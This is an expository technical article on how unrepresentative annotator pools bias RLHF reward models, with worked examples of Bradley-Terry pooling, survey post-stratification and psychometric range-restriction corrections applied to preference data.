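# Statistical corrections for unrepresentative annotators in preference data

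## How preference labels train a reward model, and where the choice of people enters

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments. People called annotators compare two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is best. The developer fits a reward model to a large collection of these choices. The reward model gives any response a numerical score, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotators are mostly contractors, crowdworkers or volunteers. They are not a random sample of the public or of the chatbot's users, so their preferences may differ from those of either group.

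Survey researchers and psychometricians (specialists in psychological measurement) have worked with unrepresentative samples for decades and have formulas for estimating what a broader group would have shown. Developers might be able to apply these formulas to preference data to estimate how a reward model would differ if other people had compared the responses. Whether this works depends first on what a reward model's scores measure.

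### From choices to scores

InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, set the pattern that most later systems follow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair becomes one record of preference data: a prompt, two responses, and which of them the annotator preferred. Other developers collect ratings or graded judgments ("A is much better"), but Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that nearly all of them reduce these to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

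Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. When the scores are equal, the probability P of choosing A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when A scores one point higher than B, and to 0.88 when A scores two points higher. Solving the formula for the score gap gives r_A − r_B = log(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of choosing A.

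The reward model itself is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula, which amounts to minimizing a sum over all comparisons:

Loss = − Σ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response is two points behind. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding five points to every response's score leaves it unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot fix the level of the scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians. A different set of annotators would change the reward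 model in a way that matters only if it changed the score gaps between responses to the same prompt.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each response's score with β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model.

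### What a pooled score measures

The standard loss pools all comparisons and has no variable for who made each choice. As *PEBS* (2026) puts it, the objective "drops the annotator". *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the annotator's identity "hidden context", meaning something that affects the labels but is not an input to the model.

Suppose many annotators compare A with B and a fraction p of them choose A. Let d be the reward gap r_A − r_B, and let σ(d) be the Bradley-Terry probability that A is chosen. The average loss on the pair is −[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))]. Its slope in d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, or d = log(p / (1 − p)). *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives as a standard result that if the scoring function can take any shape, the best gap for every pair is the log-odds of the preference probability.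 That probability is an average over the people who supplied the labels.

Suppose members of group 1 choose A with probability 0.7 and members of group 2 choose it with probability 0.3. If group 1 supplies 80% of the labels, the average probability of choosing A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the reward gap is log(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. If the two groups are equally large in the population, the average there is 0.50 and the gap is 0.

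| Group 1's share of the labels | Average probability of choosing A | Reward gap r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.38 | −0.49 |

The reward model in this example favors A even though the population is evenly split, every annotator answers honestly, and the fit is exact. More labels from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.62 more precise. The error in the average, 0.12, is group 1's excess share of the labels (0.8 − 0.5) multiplied by the disagreement between the groups (0.7 − 0.3). Where the groups agree about a pair, the mix of annotators does not affect its score. Each group is weighted by its number of labels rather than its number of people, so a group whose members each label twice as much counts double.

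Later training can enlarge the error. According to a formula that Rafailov and colleagues build on, training with the usual penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of producing A rather than B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.49 multiplies the odds by about 134, while the population's gap of 0 would leave them unchanged. DPO has the same problem, since *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that it and reward-model training lead to the same policy even when people's preferences differ.

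In real reward models, the gap fitted to the pooled labels differs from the average of the groups' own gaps, which matters for any correction. In the 80/20 pool, the fitted gap is 0.49 and the average is 0.51. That difference is trivial, but it grows when one group feels strongly. If 80% of annotators choose A with probability 0.65 and the other 20% with probability 0.01, the pool chooses A 52% of the time. The fitted gap is then slightly positive, at 0.09, while the average of the two groups' gaps is −0.42.

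A single score per response also usually cannot reproduce every average at once. In the two-group example, annotators might also compare B with a third response, C, with group 1 choosing B with probability 0.7 and group 2 with probability 0.3. If each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, the 80/20 pool chooses A over C about 71% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.88. A single Bradley-Terry model would require this to equal the sum of the pool's log-odds for A over B and B over C, which is 0.98, so no three scores fit all three averages. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of them. Training therefore settles on a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if developers compare random pairs, the trained model ranks responses by Borda count,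 the average probability that an annotator prefers the response to the alternatives.

A compromise of this kind depends on which responses the annotators saw. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, worth 6, 1 and 4 to one type and 3, 9 and 4 to the other. Raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even with unchanged preferences and unlimited data. The effect of replacing the annotators may therefore depend on the response pairs in the dataset as well as on the people.

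A trained network can also fall short of the ideal fit. A pair that splits annotators should get a small score difference, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predicted similar differences for pairs where annotators disagreed and pairs where they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Sparse labels are one likely reason. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data could not show disagreement on those pairs. Because the log-odds result describes only the ideal fit, it would be unwise to read an actual model's scores as opinion-poll figures.

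### Whose preferences, and who could have been an annotator

Survey researchers distinguish several groups of people that discussions of "human preferences" tend to treat as one. The target population is the people whose preferences the developer wants the reward model to reflect. Statistical methods cannot determine who those people should be. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses US adults. A company might reasonably choose its own users or everyone its product affects, and each choice gives a different right answer.

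The sampling frame is the list or channel from which annotators could have come. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) gives the example of a researcher who wants to study Dutch adolescents but recruits through high schools, and so cannot reach adolescents who are not in school. The US National Center for Education Statistics, in its handbook *Statistical Standards*, uses the term "coverage error" for this discrepancy between the frame and the target population. For InstructGPT, the frame was roughly the people available through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI.

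The annotator pool consists of the people who supplied the labels. It is smaller than the frame because some people decline the work and the developer turns others away. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with the researchers.

Selection bias is error that arises because the people in the data differ systematically from the people missing from it. It can enter through the sampling frame, self-selection or screening, and a large sample does not prevent it. The standard example, described in *balance* (2023), is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which sampled 10 million people from a skewed frame and predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election.

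Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model generalizes to new annotators by splitting their annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group, compared with 72.4% on annotators whose labels were in the training data. The small gap suggests that the model did not overfit much to individual annotators. But the unseen annotators came through the same vendors and screening test, so the result is little evidence of how well the model predicts the preferences of people who would not have been recruited that way.

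### The quantity to estimate

The goal is to estimate the reward model that the same procedure would have produced with labels from the target population. Only the annotators would change, while the prompts, candidate responses, annotator instructions, number of comparisons, network and loss would stay the same. This reward model is well defined in principle, though nobody can look it up.

For one pair of responses, A and B, the main quantity is the probability that a randomly drawn member of the population prefers B to A, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define it in *Judging with Confidence*. Papers on reward models often assume that the data already provide this probability. *Users as Annotators* (2025), for example, interprets the preference probability as the proportion of "the whole human population" that prefers one response. This interpretation requires annotators who resemble that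 population, whereas labels from 40 contractors estimate the proportion of contractors who prefer the response.

Correcting for unrepresentative annotators holds the prompts and labeling instructions fixed, so it doesn't correct for who wrote them. The prompts for InstructGPT came mostly from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and the researchers wrote the labeling instructions. A different group of users might have asked different things.

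The definition is also not a standard of fairness. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions and learns from customer feedback. Most customers (80%) have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is selection bias if the target population is all high school students, but if the target is the company's customers, the sample may be perfectly representative and poorer students would still hear less about the grant. Shirali and colleagues would instead train toward the average reward across types of user, though they also show that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn that average. This dispute is about how to combine preferences, and it would remain even if every annotator pool were a random sample.

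### What a correction can aim at

The least ambitious target is an average preference, such as the share of the population that prefers A to B, or one chatbot to another over some set of prompts. Estimating this population mean is a standard problem in survey statistics, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) notes that the mean of a convenience sample may be a biased estimate of it.

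A developer may want to know whether applicants who do well on a screening test go on to give labels that experts agree with. Nearly everyone it hired did well on the test, so their scores vary little, and the correlation between test score and expert agreement will usually look weaker among them than it would among all applicants. Recovering the correlation for all applicants would be useful for hiring, but it would not show which responses they prefer, because two groups can have the same correlation and opposite average preferences.

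A reward model can score any response to any prompt, including those no annotator has seen, so correcting it takes more than correcting a list of averages. Most pairs have only one label, which leaves hardly any average to correct. The adjustment therefore has to go into the training data or the loss, and the network has to generalize it to new prompts. An adjustment could get the population's overall preference between two chatbots right and still leave the scores wrong on the contested prompts where groups differ most.

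Two families of methods are available. Range-restriction corrections, from psychometrics, estimate a correlation in an unselected group from the correlation in a selected one and the change in spread that selection caused. Post-stratification, from survey research, reweights the groups in a sample so that their shares match the target population's. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply it to annotators in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Post-stratification corrects averages and, if the weights are used in training, can at least try to correct the whole function that the reward model learns. Both methods need information about the annotators, but Sana and colleagues point out that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographic records.

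## Who labels preference data and how they are selected

Developers disclosed more about their annotators between 2020 and 2023 than most do now, so papers from those years are the best source on how developers assemble an annotator pool.

### Early annotator pools

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked responses to customers' prompts, and wrote their own responses to delicate requests. The researchers also did the flagging and ranking, and set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own labels. The cutoff for the written responses was a score of 6 out of 7. Because the company could not recruit by demographics for legal reasons, it instead asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging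 text.

A voluntary, anonymous survey of the contractors drew 19 replies. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, nearly 90% had at least an undergraduate degree, and none were 65 or older. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, or four people, and Americans 17%. The contractors who didn't reply may have been different. OpenAI had run a similar survey for an earlier project on summaries, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020). The 21 respondents to that survey were more likely to be White and American.

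Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators through the same vendors, without the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened annotators' 73%, which suggests that screening had not made the pool much more uniform. But annotators chose the largest InstructGPT model's responses over GPT-3's 85% of the time, a preference strong enough that the two groups could share it and still disagree about responses closer in quality.

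For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and others through Upwork. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well, so they spot-checked writing instead of filtering on labels. On MTurk they reviewed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data, and listed those they wanted to keep. When the researchers later compared their own labels with the crowdworkers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

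Anthropic's data on harmful responses came from people who tried to provoke a model into bad behavior and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two responses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that there were 324 of these workers, all in the US, and that about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. Only 115 answered a demographic survey. About two thirds of them had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. None gave an age under 25, two were 65 or older, and one identified as Hispanic. Reweighting the labels by age or education would require matching workers' survey answers to their choices, which the researchers could not do because the survey was anonymous.

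Meta's approach was closer to OpenAI's. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes four tests for prospective annotators, one of which required candidates to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

### What developers disclose now

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. Developers mostly describe the form of the annotation task. They give few details about how they select and train annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data, and recent documents are less open about human feedback than early ones. Companies may keep records that they do not publish.

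*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes a similar situation in 2026. Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, often through vendors. In his example of a smaller contract, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks for about $500,000. The default terms often forbid the buyer to release the results openly. A developer that buys data this way may never learn who the annotators were.

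Some developers still describe their screening. The consortium behind PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, began collecting preferences in September 2024 from its own members and from outside annotators. *PLLuM* (2025) reports 70 applications for the outside positions. The consortium selected applicants based on consistency with "gold-standard" answers, clarity of justification and domain knowledge. Only people who then agreed with expert labels often enough in a calibration phase went on to live annotation.

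Doctors, lawyers and linguists are among those who now label specialized tasks, according to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers. Gordon works for Prolific, which supplies annotators. Neither the course nor Lambert's chapter gives the experts' share of the preference data for leading models. A larger share would make the pool more educated and leave fewer people without degrees whose answers a correction could weight up.

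Other labels come from language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave systems such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labeled examples. A language model has no age or education to weight by, but any bias in the guidelines, the examples or its earlier training passes into its labels. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown.

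Users also compare responses. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two responses and asked which they prefer, and visitors to the public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) choose between answers from two models. Some companies train on choices made in their own products, while others use them only for evaluation.

### From the platform to the dataset

However a developer recruits, a person's preferences reach the data only after several rounds of selection. Leaving aside the few labels from people whom the developer soon drops, the number of labels to expect from someone in the target population is a product:

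expected labels = P(on the platform) × P(takes the job) × P(passes screening) × P(is kept) × labels supplied if kept

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so modest differences compound. If members of one group are 20% less likely than others to get through each of the first four steps, and those who do then supply 20% fewer labels, the group supplies about a third as many labels per member (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Survey researchers who draw a random sample know each person's chance of selection and can weight by its inverse, but a developer would have to reconstruct that chance from whatever records it has.

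**Who is on the platform** depends on income, age, country, language and internet access. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) note in *Position* that MTurk workers are younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. According to the 2026 course, crowdworkers also tend to be more educated and to spend more time at home and alone. When the target population is US adults, official statistics supply the population shares for traits such as age, education and region. For a chatbot's users, only the company could supply these shares, and it may not know its users' education or politics.

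Pay, free time and interest in AI all affect who takes the job. Ganguli and colleagues rightly warned workers that they might see sensitive content, but the warning may have put off people who are easily upset by such content and would have judged it more severely. The OpenAI and Anthropic papers do not describe the people who saw the job and ignored it, but a company that asks for comparisons inside its own product can log which accounts it asked and which of them answered.

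Screening tests of writing favor educated people and those fluent in the language. Tests of agreement with researchers select annotators by opinion, which is what a correction would try to estimate. To measure the effect of screening, a developer would need the traits and test answers of the people it rejected. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many candidates they rejected. Those candidates ranked real responses as part of the test, so a developer that kept their rankings would have direct evidence of the preferences it had screened out.

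*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats checking annotators against expert labels as the industry's usual form of quality control, but notes that preference data typically has no "true label" because people may legitimately differ. An annotator with sincere but unusual preferences can therefore look careless. The paper instead proposes checking whether each annotator is self-consistent. This should be less likely to remove people for their opinions, though it could still favor those with firm ones. The developer or its vendor usually has the labeling history needed to study who was dropped, but it is of limited use if nobody recorded the annotators' traits.

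Annotators with more spare time, more need of the money or a faster working pace supply more labels. Survey researchers describe the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. It is often calculated as 1 / Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is person i's share of the labels. In the pool that Ganguli and colleagues describe, if labels were as concentrated as attacks, 324 people would have an effective sample size of at most about 77. Where roughly 20 people supply 80% of the labels, as in Anthropic's earlier data, the effective sample size cannot exceed about 31, however many others take part. These limits apply to what the data can show about differences between people. This stage of selection is the easiest to correct, since the developer needs only an identifier for each annotator to count people equally.

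Complete records of traits are more common in research collections. PRISM and HUMAINE, for example, recorded the demographics of people who rated chatbots.

### Labeling as a survey with an undocumented sample

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that collecting labels is much like running a web survey. In both, people see a series of questions with fixed answers, and the results are useful only if the answers are accurate and the right people gave them. However, a survey ends when the questions run out, while annotators often continue until they choose to stop. Surveys also mostly ask people about themselves, while labeling tasks more often ask for a judgment about something else. But judging which response is better requires an opinion, so the authors suspect that preference data is especially exposed to selection bias.

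Their condition for bias is that the propensity to do the work correlates with the propensity to give a particular label. They imagine a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. This person may be more willing than most to label photographs of possible violations, and also quicker to see one. For preference data, let ρ be the expected number of labels from a person, as in the product above, and let y be the probability that this person prefers response A. The average preference in the pooled labels is E[ρy] / E[ρ], and subtracting the population average, E[y], gives

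error in the average = Cov(ρ, y) / E[ρ]

with the expectations and the covariance taken over the target population. People whom the developer could never have reached count too, with ρ = 0. The formula reproduces the error of 0.12 in the earlier two-group example. Even a very unrepresentative pool gives the right average for a pair of responses if whatever drew people into the work is unrelated to their preference on that pair. Whether it is unrelated depends on the prompt. A taste for short answers may have little to do with who takes annotation work, while views on a political question could have a good deal to do with it.

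The paper considers three ways to break the link. Developers could recruit more widely, but many people have no interest in labeling data. They could train annotators to answer alike, which would reduce the influence of annotators' backgrounds but would also remove disagreement that a developer may want to capture. They could also weight the labels, but this works only if they have recorded the traits that drive both participation and preferences. Some crowdworkers give false demographic details to protect their privacy, so the weights may be based on wrong information.

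Machine learning researchers "typically don't" correct for unrepresentative annotators, according to the 2026 course. One reason it gives is that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks. Another is that researchers often collect only about three labels per item, across thousands of items, and three people cannot represent a population. But Eckman, Plank and Kreuter observe that a model learns patterns across many items, so the population's views need to be present across the dataset, not on every item.

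A more basic objection is that developers may never have wanted a sample of the public. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs that annotators might be doing. They might be extending the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to label, so it makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers, and no correction toward the public is needed. They might be supplying evidence, either about facts, where expertise matters, or about what a community thinks, where a representative pool would be suitable. Or they might have some authority to decide how the system behaves, which on Coyne's account requires random or representative selection. Testing annotators for agreement with the designers' labels makes sense only for the first job. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained InstructGPT partly toward their own preferences.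 If a developer hires this way and then calls the result "human preferences", the description does not match the purpose for which it selected the annotators.

Survey firms face similar doubts about their samples. In response, some have joined the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative, whose members have agreed since 2014 to disclose how they recruit respondents and weight their answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter ask for comparable disclosure about labels, including information about the annotators. They cite evidence that polling firms in the initiative outperform those outside it, though they attribute this to better firms being more willing to disclose.

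## Corrections for range restriction

The formulas for range restriction began in evolutionary biology. Some biologists in the 1890s hoped that the correlation between two organs was the same in every local race of a species and so could help identify species. In a 1903 paper on natural selection, the statistician Karl Pearson argued that the correlation must depend on which individuals survive, and derived formulas for the change. Psychologists later adopted the formulas for hiring and admissions, where an employer or university learns how people perform only if it accepts them. Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook *Personnel Selection* presented the versions that psychologists call Case II and Case III.

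In these formulas, X is usually a test score and Y is later performance. For annotators, X could be a trait such as age or a score on a screening test, and Y could be a preference between two responses or a measure of how well someone labels.

### Case II: selection on X itself

Case II applies when a recorded variable, X, decides who gets in. It makes two assumptions:

- The average of Y changes with X in a straight line, and the scatter of Y around the line is the same at every value of X.
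- Selection acts on X alone. Among people with the same X, those who got in have the same distribution of Y as those who did not.

Suppose an employer hires everyone above a certain test score. This cuts off the left side of the scatterplot, but the remaining points lie around the same line with the same scatter. The slope b and the scatter s_e (the standard deviation of Y around the line) are therefore the same for the people hired as for all applicants, and only the spread of X differs.

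In either group, the variance of Y is b² times the variance of X, plus s_e². The squared correlation is the share of this total that comes from the line. Let r and s_x be the correlation and the standard deviation of X in the selected group, and let R and S_X be the same quantities in the unselected group. Then

r / √(1 − r²) = b s_x / s_e

R / √(1 − R²) = b S_X / s_e

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates b and s_e. With K = S_X / s_x, the ratio of the unselected to the selected standard deviation, solving for R gives

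R = K r / √(1 − r² + K² r²)

*Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) uses the example of a correlation of 0.30 in a group with half the applicants' spread. With K = 2, the formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.53.

A selected group can also be more varied than the population, for instance if a researcher recruits from both political extremes and skips the middle. K is then below 1 and the formula lowers the correlation. *Indirect Selection*, a tutorial on these corrections, calls this range enhancement. In one of its simulations, keeping only people at the two ends of a third variable raised a correlation from 0.50 to 0.74.

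*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) simulated 5,000 people with a true correlation of 0.60 between X and Y. Among those in the top half on X, the correlation was 0.398, and Case II corrected it to 0.577. The simulated data met both assumptions, so the remaining gap from 0.60 is due to chance.

The correction magnifies chance errors along with the correlation. Dunbar and Linn illustrate this for a selected group of 100 people and a corrected correlation of 0.5:

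| K | Correlation in the selected group | Standard error before correction | Standard error after correction | Extra people needed to make up the lost precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.381 | 0.085 | 0.098 | 35 |
| 2.0 | 0.277 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 117 |
| 3.0 | 0.189 | 0.096 | 0.198 | 328 |

At K = 2 the standard error is about 1.5 times as large as before. These figures assume that the model is right. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of admissions testing, complains that researchers rarely test the assumptions and prefer corrections that make their tests look better over those that make them look worse.

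### Selection on something other than X

Employers seldom hire on one test score alone, and people also select themselves. Range restriction is therefore usually indirect, meaning that selection acted on a third variable, Z, as Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) note in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*. The *meta psycorr* command in the statistics package Stata now assumes indirect restriction by default.

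Case III covers this situation when Z is on record. It assumes that X and Y each depend on Z in a straight line with constant scatter. Part of the covariance between X and Y then comes from their shared dependence on Z, and selection on Z shrinks only that part. Restoring the variance of Z from s_z² to S_Z² adds (slope of X on Z) × (slope of Y on Z) × (S_Z² − s_z²) to the covariance. Adjusting the variances of X and Y in the same way and dividing gives

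R_XY = [r_xy + r_xz r_yz (K_Z² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_xz² (K_Z² − 1)] × [1 + r_yz² (K_Z² − 1)]}

where K_Z = S_Z / s_z and the lowercase correlations all come from the selected group. If Z is X itself, r_xz is 1 and the formula reduces to Case II. Brown and colleagues give an example in which r_xy and r_yz are 0.30, r_xz is 0.50 and K_Z is 2, and the corrected correlation is 0.50. They warn against using the correlation between X and Z among all applicants, even when it is available, because this overcorrects.

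Dunbar and Linn also selected the top half on a Z that correlated 0.90 with X. This reduced the correlation between X and Y from 0.60 to 0.414. Case III, using Z, raised it to 0.590. A researcher who had no record of Z and applied Case II to X would have got only 0.540, even though X and Z were highly correlated.

The error can be much larger when selection uses the sum of the two variables under study. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated two tests with a correlation of 0.50 and kept the people whose total was above average. A low scorer on one test could get in only by doing very well on the other, so the correlation fell to 0.05. Case II raised it only to 0.07, while the indirect correction, using the total, recovered 0.50. When the tests were uncorrelated before selection, this kind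 of selection produced a correlation of −0.47. If an AI developer hires annotators on their combined score for writing and agreement with its researchers, good writers among those hired might seem to agree less with the researchers for the same reason.

For selection on several variables at once, the statistician D. N. Lawley published a general version in 1943. It replaces the variances with matrices:

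C = C* + B (C_Z − C*_Z) Bᵀ

C* contains the variances and covariances of the other variables in the selected group, and C contains the same quantities in the unselected group. C*_Z and C_Z are the corresponding matrices for the selection variables, and B contains the slopes from regressing the other variables on the selection variables. The researcher needs C_Z, and therefore needs scores on the selection variables for people who were not selected.

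Jaehn, Hissbach and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, had scores for people who took the admission tests for German medical schools, including those who did not enroll. Among enrolled students, scores on the more widely used test had a correlation of −0.18 with grades in the first two years of medical school, and correcting for range restriction with Lawley's formula changed this to −0.23. (The sign is negative because 1.0 is the best German grade.) A developer could make the same correction if it kept the traits and test scores of every applicant for annotation work, but the result would describe its applicants. To estimate the result for the public or its users, it would need the corresponding figures for those groups.

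### Case IV: selection on an unrecorded variable

Usually nobody has recorded Z, because it is a mixture of recommendations, impressions and people's own decisions to apply. Hunter and colleagues proposed a correction for this situation, which later papers call Case IV. Le and Schmidt, in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, describe the steps. The method separates the true score behind X from measurement error and assumes that selection narrowed only the true scores. The ratio of standard deviations for true scores, K_T, is therefore larger than K:

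K_T² = 1 + (K² − 1) / r_xx

where r_xx is the reliability of X in the selected group, the share of its variance that is not measurement error. The researcher then divides the observed correlation by √(r_xx r_yy), where r_yy is the reliability of Y, and applies Case II with K_T in place of K.

With K = 1.43 and r_xx = 0.8, K_T is 1.52. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliability of Y is 0.6, Case IV gives 0.59, compared with 0.41 from Case II. Most of this difference comes from removing measurement error. If X and Y have no measurement error, Case IV and Case II give the same answer.

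Case IV requires no data on Z because it assumes Z affects Y only through X. *Revisiting Case IV* (2013) points out that this assumption is untestable, argues that it may be hard to meet, and finds that earlier simulations underestimated the bias. *Admission testing for higher education* nonetheless applies Case IV to university applicants who chose not to enroll or who later dropped out. Their situation resembles that of annotators who ignore a job advertisement or leave early. For annotators, Z might include interest in AI, and X might be education. The assumption would then fail if equally educated people preferred different responses depending on their interest in AI.

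### Which correlations a developer could correct

Researchers have used these formulas well outside hiring. *The academic wanderer* (2021) applies Cases II and III to scientists' careers, and *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a related method from econometrics on tables of AI benchmark scores. No machine-learning preprint seems to have applied the formulas to preference data, so the rest of this section is a derivation with made-up data.

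The correction applies most directly to the correlation between a trait and a preference. Suppose 90% of a pool have a degree, roughly as in the survey of InstructGPT's annotators, and having a degree correlates at 0.10 with preferring the longer of two responses. The standard deviation of a yes/no trait that a share q of people have is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.30 in this pool. In a population where a third of people have degrees, it is 0.47, so K is 1.57 and the corrected correlation is 0.16. Because a trait that hardly varies in the pool can look less important than it is, developers should account for range restriction when deciding which traits to record or weight by.

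Developers can also use the formulas as psychologists do, to evaluate hiring tests. Dunbar and Linn consider a test used for selection, which has a true correlation of 0.50 with performance, and an unused test, which has one of 0.45. They calculate that if the employer hires only the top 30% on the selection test, the correlations among those hired fall to 0.29 for that test and 0.33 for the unused one. A developer that compares screening tests only on annotators it has already hired could therefore replace the better test with the worse one.

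A reliability coefficient can be corrected too. Suppose a developer estimates each annotator's taste for short responses from their labels, and the estimates have a reliability of 0.60. If selection narrowed the range of X, it also narrowed the real differences in taste that go with X, while the noise in the estimates stayed the same. The correction is

R_yy = 1 − (1 − r_yy) / (1 − r² + K² r²)

where r_yy and R_yy are the reliabilities in the selected and unselected groups. With r = 0.30 and K = 2, the reliability in the population is 0.69, by Brown and colleagues' calculation. The same labeling task would distinguish people's tastes better in a more varied group.

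Agreement between reward scores and human judgments is a less obvious case. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, reports rank correlations with human ratings of 0.42 when its model scores items singly and 0.55 when it compares them in pairs. The observations in these correlations are test items, so the relevant spread is in the items' scores. If a developer had tested a reward model only on good responses and found an ordinary correlation of 0.42, Case II could estimate the correlation over a wider range of quality, which would be 0.57 with K = 1.5. That estimate would still be for agreement with the same people. To estimate agreement with other people, the developer would first have to estimate their judgments.

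### Why a corrected correlation is not a preference

Because a correlation leaves out averages, correcting it does not correct a preference. Suppose 66% of an annotator pool choose response A over response B. Some trait, in units of the population's standard deviation, lowers the probability of choosing A by 0.10 per unit. The pool averages 0.6 below the population mean on the trait and has a standard deviation of 0.7. If choices are coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, their standard deviation in the pool is √(0.66 × 0.34) = 0.474, and the correlation there is

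r = −0.10 × 0.7 / 0.474 = −0.15

With K = 1/0.7 = 1.43, Case II corrects this to −0.21. The exact population figure is −0.20. The formula is slightly off because it assumes constant scatter, and the scatter of a yes/no choice depends on its probability. The corrected correlation is stronger, but it doesn't give the share of the population that would choose A.

That share comes from the regression line. Since the population averages 0.6 higher on the trait, the estimate is

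0.66 − 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.60

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B falls from 0.66 to 0.41. If the pool had matched the population's average on the trait, and the slope and spread had been unchanged, Case II would have corrected the correlation by the same amount, but the preference estimate would have stayed at 66%.

The older theory does include averages. *A further note on multivariate selection* (Aitken, 1936) gives a formula for them alongside the one for variances. When selection changes the average of X, the average of Y changes by the slope times that amount. Aitken also notes that a further selection restoring the original variances of the selected variables would restore all the others, so a researcher can run the calculation backward. Psychologists usually want the correlation, so their formulas leave the averages out.

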